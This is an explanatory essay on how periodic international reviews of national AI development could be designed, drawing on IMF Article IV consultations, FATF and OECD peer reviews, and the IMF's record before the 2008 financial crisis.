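# Periodic international reviews of national AI development, modeled on economic surveillance

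## What would an international review of a country's AI development be?

In an international review of a country's AI development, an international body would regularly examine how much computing power the country has for AI, what its most capable AI models can do, and what its government and companies do to keep those models safe. The idea is modeled on the work of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which examines almost every national economy at regular intervals and reports to its member governments. No international body appears to conduct such reviews of AI today, although some existing arrangements cover parts of this work.

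A review might begin some months before a visit, when the reviewers send the government the same questionnaire that every participating country receives. It would cover how many advanced AI chips the country's data centers hold, how large the past year's biggest training runs were, which models were tested for dangerous abilities and with what results, and what accidents developers reported. A small team would then spend a week or two in the country, going through the answers with ministries and regulators, talking to the main developers, and asking what the government plans to do about the weaknesses. The team would write a report, the government would add its comments, and representatives of other states would discuss both. A year or two later, the team would return and start by reviewing what had changed.

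Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Country reviews could be one way to provide these.

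### The vocabulary

In economics, *surveillance* means that an international body regularly monitors a country's policies and conditions and reports its findings, in public or in confidence. The IMF's main instrument for this is the Article IV consultation, named after the treaty article that requires it. Pazarbasioglu (2024), in *New Surveillance Tests*, likens it to a periodic health check: IMF staff assess the main economic developments, discuss with the country's authorities how they intend to respond, and report to the IMF's executive board.

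In other reviews, called *peer reviews*, states examine another state's policies, usually with a secretariat doing the preparation. A *mutual evaluation* is a peer review that grades the state against an agreed list of standards. The best-known are those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model for the G7* explains that the FATF periodically assesses whether each member complies with its recommendations on paper and whether the measures work, and that it puts countries that fall short on a "grey" or "black" list.

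*Verification* means checking a state's declarations against independent evidence, such as inspections, records or satellite images. Reviewers of any kind can do a lot of verification or very little, and if they do very little, their review is only as accurate as the figures the government provides.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. The usual measure of training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. Several governments apply special rules to models above a compute threshold, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts those thresholds all at around 10²⁶ FLOP. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

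A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, especially dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Apollo Research, which runs such tests, wrote in a comment on a UN report that most testers are either dedicated teams inside AI companies or outside parties, who often specialize in one type of risk. A *safety framework*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's written rules for which precautions apply at which level of capability.

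Companies do most of the work on evaluations and safety frameworks, and they own much of the compute. Finance ministries, central banks and statistics offices already compile much of what the IMF asks for in its economic reviews, but a government preparing for an AI review would often have to get the information from private developers first. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and that they protect employees who blow the whistle.

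### Four purposes, and the data each one needs

The information reviewers should collect depends on the purpose of the review. The most modest purpose is to establish shared facts, so that governments negotiating over AI or planning for it start from the same figures. Those figures can be a year old and somewhat rough, and most need not be secret, but they do have to be comparable, which is hard to achieve. If one country counts every AI chip it has imported and another counts only the chips in its largest data centers, comparing the totals won't reliably show which has more. Rules are also hard to compare. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, use official documents to compare seven countries and the European Union, and point out that a binding rule and a detailed voluntary framework can address the same problem while creating different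 duties.

Reviews meant to give early warning need less breadth and much more speed. Last year's averages are nearly worthless for learning that a dangerous capability is close before it arrives. *The Closing Window* argues that governments need to know before any developer builds a catastrophically dangerous system and before AI systems can automate AI research, and that they should track progress in other countries as well as at home. The useful data would be recent test results, including those for unreleased models, and information about large new training runs, incidents and near misses. Only a handful of countries could supply most of this. A visit every year or two would not be enough, so reviewers would need reports in between. Their methods for assessing danger would also be limited. The same paper acknowledges that work on how AI could cause catastrophe is at an early stage and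 that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

A review can also put pressure on governments to improve. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned that authorities in many jurisdictions have no effective way to manage how companies build and deploy frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. A warning that general doesn't embarrass any particular government. A review would have to judge a named country, which requires an agreed standard and evidence of what the country does in practice.

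*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, searched the jurisdictions' rules and guidelines for, among other things, controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override an AI system. It found four mentions, three in a 2026 framework from the Australian state of New South Wales and one in India's 2025 guidelines. A reviewer could use that finding to press the other eighteen jurisdictions. But the finding covers only documents, and a team would have to visit to learn whether anyone in Sydney or Delhi runs the tests.

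Between rivals, a review has a different purpose, which is to reassure each side that the other is not secretly building what it has promised not to build. Broad coverage and public grades add little to this reassurance. The review needs to establish a few facts, chiefly where the advanced chips are and what they are running, using evidence that holds up even if the other government is lying. Only the parties need to see that evidence, and each will want the inspectors to learn as little else as possible. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sketches a multilateral body that would rely mainly on continuous verification through automatic logs from mechanisms on the chips themselves, with compliance reviews at set intervals as a supplement.

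A single review is unlikely to serve all these purposes equally well. For example, a government might tell reviewers about a near miss in confidence so that others can prepare, but withhold it if reporting it would lower a published grade.

### Where the idea comes from

The case for measuring AI roughly as governments measure an economy goes back at least to August 2021, when Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They observed that governments manage the economy with metrics such as inflation but learn about AI largely by convening experts, which is slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI and to repeat the measurements over time.

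They argued that much of the raw material already existed in research papers, benchmarks and tests of commercial products. One of their examples is the 2018 "Gender Shades" project, which found that companies' computer vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019, a US standards agency tested more than a hundred face recognition systems. Governments could turn such occasional audits into a continuous source of information.

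Several of the uses they list resemble the purposes of a country review. Published rankings of AI systems, for instance by fairness, would push companies to compete for the top places. Tracking who uses large amounts of compute would give early warning, because the potential impact of language models grows with the compute that goes into them. Governments could also compare countries' AI ecosystems using better data than existing indices offer. The institutions behind those indices tend to lack government-level access, and some may not last.

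Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is still far from an international review. It includes the equivalent of a national statistics office but not of the IMF. Each government would monitor AI for its own benefit and compare countries mainly to find its own strengths and weaknesses, although Whittlestone and Clark hoped this would also help international coordination. They expected governments to study what is commercially available and not to seek privileged access to company information, with some exceptions for security. That was a reasonable limit for face recognition in 2021, but applied to frontier models it would leave out the unreleased ones, where early warning matters most.

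Two years later another group proposed an international body. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, took as their model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments. Their observatory would have six functions:

- a standardized global database of AI incidents
- a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects
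- a shared body of data on the field, including spending, geography and uses
- working groups on AI's effects in areas such as jobs, education and health care
- policy options and model laws that governments could adapt
- an annual report on the state of AI, with scenarios for the following two to three years

Like the climate panel, the observatory would concentrate on facts and analysis and leave most policy prescriptions to governments, but it would have to work much faster. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) includes the observatory in a larger scheme, with reports as close to real time as possible and a registry of each system's testing history, partly to help countries that cannot evaluate such systems themselves.

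All this would do well at establishing shared facts and would provide some early warning. But the observations are mostly of AI systems. A country would appear as an entry in the spending data or as a user of some product, and nobody would visit it or review its policies with its officials. Much the same is true of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. The panel could give governments a common base of evidence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

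Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, drew the explicit comparison with the IMF in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They called for "technoprudentialism", a word modeled on "macroprudential", which describes financial policy that protects the stability of the whole system rather than the soundness of single banks. A technoprudential authority would identify and reduce AI's risks to global stability without choking off innovation, much as the IMF and the Financial Stability Board try to do for finance.

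Bremmer and Suleyman wanted at least three institutions. A scientific panel would establish facts. To limit an arms race, the United States and China would accept monitoring of chips and data centers, possibly by a third party. A Geotechnology Stability Board would handle crises. It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). The new board would look for weak points, coordinate national responses and deal directly with the largest technology companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous open model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

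The resemblance to the IMF's country reviews, known as Article IV consultations, is weaker than the article's reference to the Fund suggests. The article cites the Fund for its role in guarding financial stability and does not mention these reviews. *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, in which Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) restate their principles for the IMF's own magazine, does not propose country reviews either. But one of those principles is a good argument for them. Bremmer and Suleyman hold that AI governance must be "impermeable" because a single dangerous model from the worst-governed country could do harm everywhere. If they are right, someone has to find out which countries govern AI badly.

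The argument is weaker on politics. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) expects the new institutions to sit "above" geopolitics, as financial ones largely do. This is a big assumption about a technology that, by Bremmer and Suleyman's own account, Washington and Beijing both treat as a zero-sum contest. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also borrows from finance, drawing on capital requirements and stress tests to propose an early-warning and response system for frontier AI. Supervisors apply those tools to individual banks, so this approach leads toward supervising developers more than reviewing countries.

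Country review is unusual in this literature. Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, ranging from scientific panels to joint research projects, and regular surveillance of countries is not among them. The survey mentions the IMF as an institution that shapes domestic policy through its loan conditions, which are separate from its Article IV consultations. Many of the proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its nuclear inspections. Treaty drafts can also include a different kind of review. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a technical body reviews AI models to see whether the treaty's thresholds need to change.

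The most useful precedent in the survey comes from Ian Stewart, a critic of the IAEA analogy. He doubts that inspectors could safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material, and points instead to the agency's advisory missions, which independently assess whether a country that wants a nuclear program has its regulation ready. Such a mission is much closer to an IMF visit than to arms control. Maas and Villalobos also record a worry that a scientific panel on digital technology would struggle because companies restrict access to their data. Country reviews might do better, since a government can choose to require disclosure from companies on its territory.

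*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organization, is probably the closest published proposal. The forum would operate under the G20 group of large economies, with major AI companies as voting members alongside states, and would agree on standards without a treaty. Domestic regulators would go through peer reviews like those run by the Financial Stability Board and the FATF, and countries that ignored the standards would risk losing business and investment. But the proposal gives peer review only a sentence or two and doesn't specify an interval between reviews, a list of data or a procedure for visits. The reviews would also examine regulators rather than a country's compute or the capabilities of its models.

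The Responsible AI Institute recommends the FATF as a model for the G7's work on AI, but includes periodic country assessments among the features that do not easily apply to AI safety. One likely obstacle is that the FATF grades its members against a settled list of recommendations, and AI safety has no list of comparable standing.

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for an AI counterpart to the Article IV consultation. Eight searches of the web, preprints and news in December 2026 found none, though they could have missed an unpublished government paper or a proposal in another language. The searches paired AI with Article IV, the IMF, the FATF, the Financial Stability Board and the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights. Existing proposals don't specify who would send the review team or how often, which figures the team could ask for or how far it could check them,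 who would read the report, or what would happen after an unfavorable one.

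## How does the IMF review an economy?

The IMF's rules for Article IV consultations specify most of what proposals for AI reviews leave open. The Fund has 191 members and held 117 consultations in its 2023/24 financial year, according to the IMF's *What We Do*.

The IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022) sets a 12-month consultation cycle for most members, with a three-month grace period. Countries with most types of IMF loan are on a 24-month cycle. Some other members can also choose a longer cycle, unless they matter to global or regional stability or appear to be at risk.

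These deadlines are expectations, not legal duties. If a consultation is more than a year overdue, the IMF's managing director may write to the government, and again each year after that. Twice a year the Fund publishes a list of members that are more than 18 months late, most recently for June 30, 2026. A government can delay its review for years, but once it is more than 18 months late, staff must usually brief the Fund's executive board on its economy anyway.

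### From the first questionnaire to the published report

The staff who follow a country keep in touch with its officials throughout the year. Before a visit, which the Fund calls a mission, they may ask for data and send a questionnaire. They also write an internal policy note with the advice they intend to give. Other departments review the note, partly to check that the team treats its country as other teams treat similar ones, and the Fund's management must approve it. The staff arrive with this position and revise it as they learn more.

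During the mission, IMF staff meet the finance ministry and the central bank, and typically also legislators, businesses, labor unions and civil society groups. At the end, they summarize their main findings in a concluding statement and go through it with senior officials. The government decides whether the Fund may publish that statement, but the Fund can issue a press release about the mission without the government's consent.

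Back at headquarters, the team writes the staff report. It must include a forecast for the next several years, an assessment of the risks, concrete advice, and the government's own views. It must also describe how the government responded to the main advice from earlier consultations and grade the country's data. Staff may not negotiate the report with the government or show officials a draft, although they can share tables and other factual material to catch errors. They must raise every issue in the report with officials beforehand.

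The executive board normally discusses the report within 65 days of the end of the talks, or 90 days for countries eligible for the Fund's cheapest loans. Each executive director represents one country or a group of countries, and their votes depend mostly on those countries' quotas, the financial contributions the Fund assigns them. The director for the reviewed country submits a written statement, the other directors discuss the country's policies and question the staff, and the chair sums up. The board can skip the meeting for reports that meet certain criteria.

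The government then has to agree to publication. The Fund presumes that it will, and most governments do, but seven of the countries evaluated in 2016 withheld their reports, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF surveillance*. Before publication, a government can ask for factual corrections and deletions. The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund’s Transparency Policy* (2026) allows deletions only of information that could move markets and policy plans that the government has not yet announced. The government should make its requests at least two days before the board meets, and it has a right to publish a reply.

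For example, the board considered the report on Australia on February 9, 2026. The IMF's *Australia* contains the published documents, including the staff report, a press release with the board's views, and a statement by the alternate executive director for Australia.

Officials can also give the staff information in confidence. The two sides agree on whether it stays with staff and management, goes to the board, or becomes public. But the staff can't promise to withhold information the board needs to do its job, including the government's actual policy plans. They can usually withhold ideas that officials have only raised informally.

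This last rule would be hard to copy for AI. Directors from rival states sit on the IMF's board, and governments have come to accept that these rivals read about their budget plans. They would be much more reluctant to let rivals read about the abilities of an unreleased model. AI reviewers would probably need to keep some findings from their own board, which would make it harder for the other states to judge how good the review was.

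### What members must do, and what they can ignore

The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, dates from 1944, when countries kept their exchange rates fixed. After that system collapsed, members rewrote Article IV, and the new text took effect in April 1978. The revision extended the Fund's mandate beyond exchange rates to monetary, fiscal and financial policy, according to Pazarbasioglu's history for the IMF.

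Under the new article, every member must consult with the Fund and supply the information the Fund needs. A member must also achieve certain results on exchange rates, including not manipulating its rate to gain an unfair competitive advantage. On domestic policy, it only has to make its best efforts toward orderly growth and reasonably stable prices. It has no duty to follow the staff's advice.

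Even the firm duties are difficult to enforce. To find that a country has manipulated its currency, the Fund has to establish what the government intended. A 2006 IMF legal paper explains that the Fund makes this judgment itself and need not accept the government's account of its motives. But it must give the country the benefit of any reasonable doubt.

The executive board has interpreted Article IV in a series of decisions. Under the 2007 decision, which China opposed, staff were to judge a country's policies mainly by whether they kept its payments to and from the rest of the world stable. In 2012 the board replaced it with the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which is still in force. It contains five principles for members' policies, of which the ban on manipulation is an obligation and the other four are recommendations. A country that follows all five counts as meeting its duties under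 the article.

The 2012 decision also brought *spillovers*, the effects of one country's policies on others, into the consultations. In *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice*, former IMF official Mühleisen (2026) stresses that the Fund is obliged to point out such effects when a major economy causes them. The country must discuss them and provide data, but it does not have to change a domestic policy that harms other countries as long as the policy promotes its own stability. The Fund also strongly encourages the 20 largest emitters of greenhouse gases to discuss their contribution to the global effort on climate change, but they can decline.

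For AI, this would be a serious weakness, because an accident or a misused model in one country could hurt people elsewhere. If states copied the IMF's rules unchanged, reviewers could press a government hardest about risks to its own population, while a government whose companies endangered people abroad would have little obligation to other countries beyond discussing the danger.

The Fund could cover some of AI's effects under its existing rules, which require staff to examine any issue that significantly affects a country's economic stability. A statement from the IMF (2026) after its April ministerial meeting lists AI among the sources of systemic risk that surveillance should monitor more closely. The Fund was also due to review its surveillance and set new priorities before its October 2026 annual meetings, and the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance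 and the Upcoming Review* lists AI among the policy areas at issue. But where the Fund lacks expertise, its staff analyze an issue with outside help and don't normally give specific policy advice. They could reasonably warn a government that its banks have lent too much to data centers, but they would have little basis for telling it how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### The duty to supply data, and its exemption for companies

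The main rule on data, Article VIII, section 5, of the treaty, lists the minimum that members must supply, including the balance of payments (a country's transactions with the rest of the world), national income, price indices and exchange controls. Members must be as detailed and accurate as practicable and avoid "mere estimates" where they can. The Fund must allow for their differing abilities to collect data.

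The same section of the IMF's Articles exempts members from providing information in such detail "that the affairs of individuals or corporations are disclosed." In economic statistics, this limits reviewers only a little. Millions of households and companies contribute to a figure such as national income, so the total reveals nothing about any one of them.

AI is different because a few companies hold most of the data. Suppose two companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips in a country, and the government reports a national total of one million. The company with 600,000 chips can subtract its own and learn that its rival has about 400,000. If only one company in the country trains frontier models, the national figure for the largest training run is that company's figure. Test results can't be added up at all, because each describes a particular model. A government could therefore use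 the exemption to withhold most of what an AI reviewer would want to know.

Under the U.S. Code's *Obtaining and furnishing information to the Fund*, the president can require any person or company to supply data that the IMF has requested, and can use subpoenas and the courts if they refuse. The government may not pass on data detailed enough to disclose the affairs of any person or corporation. This is stricter than the IMF's treaty, which lets governments withhold company details but doesn't forbid them from sharing them. An official who leaks the data can go to prison for up to five years. A related executive order also allows the government to withhold information from international organizations for reasons of military security, an exception that could cover a lot of AI work.

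The United States already has a legal model for making companies report to their own government on behalf of an international body. Passing the data from the government to the reviewers would need different rules. States could agree to share company-level data with a small number of cleared reviewers. They could also report ranges instead of exact figures, or let a national agency examine the companies' data and share only its conclusions. The last option would require the reviewers to trust the agency.

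During a consultation, IMF staff work mainly from information that governments give them, rather than from inspections. They compare it with other evidence and may supplement it with figures from outside organizations. Each staff report grades the country's data on a four-step scale from A (adequate for surveillance) to D (serious shortcomings that significantly hamper surveillance). If the grade is C or D, staff must discuss the problems in the main text of the report and talk to the government about fixing them. A 2003 IMF paper on breaches of the duty to provide data covers remedies and sanctions, the most severe being compulsory withdrawal from the Fund. The best-known dispute was with Argentina, which the Fund censured in 2013 over its inflation and growth figures.

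Changing the list of required data is slow. In March 2022 the board considered additions including figures on central banks' purchases and sales of foreign currency. Many directors had reservations, and most noted that such data can be market sensitive, according to the IMF's *Furnishing of Information*. The board did not conclude the review until April 2024. Some items on the treaty's list are now out of date, but instead of amending the treaty, the Fund doesn't penalize members that fail to supply them. A list of AI data would age far faster, so it would make sense to put only the general duty to report data in a treaty and leave the details to a body that can change them every few months.

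### Common standards and deeper checks on finance

The IMF can compare data across countries because economists spent decades developing common definitions. The most important are in the System of National Accounts, which the IMF maintains with the United Nations, the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission. The system defines, for example, what counts as investment and what counts as consumption, so a team working on Chile can compare its figures with those for South Korea.

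Other standards cover the publication of economic data. When crises hit Mexico, East Asia and other economies in the 1990s, investors often lacked basic facts such as how much foreign currency the central bank had left. The IMF began to press governments to publish such data as well as send it to the Fund, and in 1996 it created the Special Data Dissemination Standard. Countries join voluntarily, but members commit to publishing specified statistics on a schedule they announce in advance, generally with consumer prices every month and national accounts every quarter. Outsiders can then notice when a figure is late or looks wrong. AI has nothing comparable yet, and a publication standard might be easier to start with than reviews, because it needs no missions and countries could join one at a time.

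The IMF calls these consultations *bilateral* surveillance because each concerns one member. Its *multilateral* surveillance covers the world economy as a whole, mainly through reports such as the *World Economic Outlook*, which appears twice a year. Country teams use the Fund's global assumptions in their forecasts, and what they learn about a large economy should inform its global analysis, although Mühleisen complains that their findings often don't make it into the main global reports. An AI body would need both kinds of surveillance. A country report could describe the chips in one country's data centers, but a company can rent computing power in several countries at once, and a review of any one of them could miss most of what the company uses.

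The Fund also reviews countries' financial sectors more thoroughly through its Financial Sector Assessment Program. Specialists examine how well a country supervises its banks and markets, whether it could handle a crisis, and whether its banks would survive a severe shock. The program was entirely voluntary until 2010. After the 2008 financial crisis showed that the Fund had badly underestimated financial risks, it made the assessments mandatory for countries with systemically important financial sectors. The Bretton Woods Project counted 29 such countries by 2018, each due for an assessment every five years, and the Fund has since added more.

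The Financial Sector Assessment Program is probably the part of the system that suits AI best. Assessments are mandatory for countries whose financial sectors matter most to everyone else, so the rich countries that host the biggest banks can't treat them as something for poor or badly run countries. An AI equivalent would give the handful of countries with frontier developers a long, technical assessment and everyone else a lighter review. The program also has experience protecting confidential data. In some assessments, the national supervisor runs the stress tests on its own data about individual banks and gives the IMF's team only the combined results. A government's AI safety institute could do the same with tests of unreleased models, though combined results would not hide much in a country with only two or three developers.

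### How the OECD does it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, also reviews economies in its Economic Surveys, usually every two years. The early stages are similar to the IMF's. OECD staff visit the country, talk to officials and others, and write a draft.

The draft then goes to the Economic and Development Review Committee, which is made up of officials from the member states. Two countries act as lead examiners, and a delegation from the reviewed country answers questions about the draft and the country's policies. The staff revise the text in light of the discussion. The whole committee, including the reviewed country, then approves the survey and publishes it as its own.

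The IMF gives the reviewed government no say in the wording of the staff report, whereas the OECD lets it help settle the text. The OECD's approach makes it easier for one government to soften a criticism, but a government that has agreed to a text will find it harder to dismiss. The OECD's examiners are also officials who do similar jobs at home and know the usual excuses. For AI, the choice between the two approaches would depend partly on where the expertise is. Few governments have enough officials who understand frontier models to properly examine a draft report on another country, so a committee on the OECD's model might defer to the staff or to the two or three delegations that have such officials.

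### What the system depends on

The IMF can review economies this way partly because economists have largely agreed on what to measure. IMF staff and government ministries argue about whether inflation is too high or what causes it, but seldom about how to define it. Reviewers of AI would have to develop many of their measures while using them, and a government that disliked a finding could blame the method.

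The Fund also has a large permanent staff. Its country teams follow an economy between missions, and other departments can compare each team's work with that of dozens of others. Under the Articles of Agreement, the staff owe their duty entirely to the Fund, and member countries must not try to influence them. An AI review body would need the same protection, and it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers it reviews.

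Nearly every country belongs to the IMF, so a visit from its staff is routine and doesn't imply suspicion. Wide membership also lets staff judge a country against others in similar circumstances, which is how the Fund defines *evenhandedness*. An AI review could work with fewer countries, because few have frontier developers, but it would be weakened much more if one of those few stayed out.

Finally, countries accepted the consultations as part of a package that includes the right to borrow in a crisis and technical help with running their economies. The Bretton Woods Project points out that a government hoping for a loan, or anxious about its creditworthiness, has reason to follow advice that is formally optional. This incentive works best on countries that might need the money. According to the IMF's guidance, its advice on monetary policy and external accounts tends to carry little weight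 in advanced economies, possibly because they have plenty of experts of their own. The countries that lead in AI would be in much the same position, and an AI body without loans would have to offer them something else they want.

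## Has economic surveillance caught problems and changed policy?

The IMF has warned some smaller economies about dangers that turned out to be real. But before the 2008 financial crisis, it reassured the countries where the crisis began. Its influence on policy is harder to establish and appears weakest in the largest economies.

### What the Fund told its members before 2008

The most thorough account of the failure is the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The office belongs to the IMF but works independently of its management. Its evaluators examined surveillance from 2004 to 2007, using internal and published documents. They also interviewed IMF staff, board members, national officials and people in private finance, compared the accounts, and dropped any view held by only one person unless other evidence supported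 it. They asked whether the Fund had noticed the weaknesses that made the crisis possible, which is a fairer test than whether it had predicted the crisis, although they had the benefit of hindsight.

By that test, the Fund did badly. Its staff did not discuss the decline in American mortgage lending standards until the crisis had started. They first analyzed subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, in July 2007, more than six months after trouble surfaced. They believed banks had made the system safer by packaging loans into securities and selling them to investors around the world. In their 2007 report on the United States, they called a soft landing the most likely outcome.

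The Fund also recommended the American and British approach to other countries. Staff criticized German and Canadian banks for earning less than their competitors and wanted to remove obstacles to financial innovation. The evaluators point out that some of those obstacles helped protect the two countries during the crisis.

Iceland's banking sector grew from about the size of the country's annual output in 2003 to nearly ten times that size. In its 2007 report, the IMF mentioned this growth but worried more about overheating, and called the country's prospects "enviable". After the 2007 consultation, Iceland had no IMF mission chief for about six months. In August 2008, shortly before the banks collapsed, the IMF issued a fairly reassuring report on the country's financial sector and an alarming one on its economy.

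Some people at the Fund had seen the danger. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks from lending to each other. The Fund posted the speech on its website, but nobody followed up on it. The *Global Financial Stability Report*, one of the Fund's two main global reports, also listed many of the relevant risks, but under optimistic headlines. In a later survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that review countries said they seldom or never used the report.

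An AI review body could fail in the same way. Its technical experts might spot a danger in a new kind of model while its country teams kept writing favorable reports. The body could guard against this by requiring each team to answer such warnings in writing before finishing a report.

### Would more access have helped?

The United States had no assessment under the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program before the crisis. Between 2004 and 2007, the IMF repeatedly asked to conduct one, but the American authorities did not agree. The evaluators regret this, because a team of financial specialists might have followed up on the risks in the global reports.

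Assessments of other countries give reason for doubt. In a follow-up assessment of the United Kingdom in February 2006, IMF staff noticed that subprime lending was growing and that banks relied more on borrowing from financial markets, but they still judged the British banking system one of the strongest in the advanced economies. An update on Ireland later that year was also positive. Specialists did better in Switzerland in May 2007, raising concerns about how much the two largest banks had borrowed and how exposed they were abroad. UBS, one of the two, needed a government rescue the following year. But the Fund's main 2007 report on Switzerland played down the risks to the financial system as a whole.

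The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that lack of data was not a core reason for the IMF's failure to warn of the global financial crisis. Country teams in advanced economies usually got the data they asked for, but they ignored or misread a lot of it, including figures on credit growth and household debt. In April 2008 the Fund estimated, without additional access to data, that financial losses could reach about $1 trillion. Senior officials in some advanced economies called the estimate alarmist.

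This is a useful warning for AI, where proposals for international oversight concentrate on what reviewers would be allowed to see. Access matters more for AI than it did for the American economy, since much less information about AI is public. But reviewers would also need a different view from the developers' of what could go wrong, or they could read every test result and still be wrongly reassured.

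The Fund's warnings were better for emerging economies. After the crises of the 1990s, staff covering these countries were watching for signs of trouble, and in 2001 the Fund began a regular exercise to identify the countries most at risk. Using data from September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program as having medium or high vulnerability. Simply flagging many countries could produce the same result, but the evaluators also credit the exercise with strengthening the staff's warnings.

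The exercise left out the advanced economies. Some senior staff and board members had suggested including them as early as 2003–04. It is not entirely clear why the Fund decided against it, though some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments. In 2009 the Fund created a version for advanced economies and ran it on 2006 data, which showed the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk. Staff designed that version knowing which countries had failed, so the result proves little about what they would have found at the time. But because these countries were left out, nobody checked. AI reviewers might be tempted to leave out the leading countries too, because it would be easier to send tough questionnaires to countries that import AI than to the few that build it.

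### Why the staff stayed optimistic

The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink. The staff were mostly macroeconomists with similar training, who believed that markets would keep banks in check and that rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Their main model of the economy included financial markets only in the crudest form. The macroeconomists also tended to undervalue financial specialists, who used different methods.

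The staff's one big worry was that the American trade deficit would end in a collapse of the dollar. To prevent this, they kept urging the United States to reduce its budget deficit. In 2006 one of the Fund's own departments showed that the country's external deficit had followed household saving closely and the budget balance hardly at all, but the staff's advice stayed much the same.

Deference also played a part. The staff knew that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had more economists and better information on individual banks, and the evaluators write that the staff were sometimes "in awe" of the authorities' expertise. They call this intellectual capture, in which reviewers come to share the views of the people they review. AI reviewers would be at least as vulnerable to it, because a frontier model's developers know far more about it than any visiting reviewer, and many qualified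 reviewers would have worked for a company that develops such models.

Overall, the evaluators judged that politics was not a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship. Staff and management said that the American authorities had not openly pressed them to change their message. Officials in some other large advanced economies did press them, and a staff member who worked on one large country described the final meetings as negotiations over wording. Several senior staff felt that strong dissent could ruin a career. Many expected management to side with the government in a dispute. Governments had asked for particular mission members to be removed in only a few cases, but staff throughout the Fund knew about those cases.

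The evidence for self-censorship is mainly what people said afterward, and they had some reason to prefer that explanation, because keeping quiet about a danger is less embarrassing than missing it. Still, staff felt more comfortable giving harsh messages to smaller countries, which is consistent with self-censorship.

When the evaluation came out in February 2011, the Fund's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the Fund's failure to warn early and clearly enough a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor. Many of the causes were already familiar, and earlier reviews had raised some of them more than a decade before. In 2026 Mühleisen was still asking the Fund to protect country reports from being weakened. He suggests regularly surveying staff on whether their messages reach the board and the public without substantial weakening.

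### Disputes with China and Argentina

In June 2007 the IMF's board told staff to look harder at exchange rates and to say when a currency was "fundamentally misaligned". China tightly controlled its currency, the renminbi, and members of the US Congress were calling for penalties over it, so such a finding would have been very unwelcome in Beijing. The IMF had completed a consultation with China in 2006 and did not complete another until July 2009, a month after it dropped the requirement to use the label.

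The decision also affected countries other than China. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office notes that by December 2008, consultations with several members, which it does not name, were badly delayed while the Fund argued internally about how to apply the decision. The delays came during some of the most important months of the crisis. In Latvia, staff had clearly warned of an overheated economy and vulnerable banks, but the new emphasis on exchange rates damaged relations with the government just before the crisis hit.

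The Fund completed no reviews of China, one of the world's largest economies, for nearly three years because of a dispute over one phrase. Staff continued to criticize the exchange rate after the phrase was dropped. According to Mühleisen, their 2026 report estimates that the renminbi is undervalued by 12 to 21 percent. An AI review body could avoid this kind of dispute by letting its staff describe weak safeguards in detail without requiring them to declare a country "unsafe".

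The dispute with Argentina was about false statistics. The government took control of the consumer price index in early 2007 and reported average inflation of about 8 percent a year from then until 2011. Using supermarket prices collected from the internet, the economist Alberto Cavallo found a rate of about 20 percent over the same period. Private economists estimated more than 20 percent, and the government fined firms for publishing their own estimates. The IMF had little leverage because Argentina had paid off its debt to the Fund in 2006 and had stopped holding consultations.

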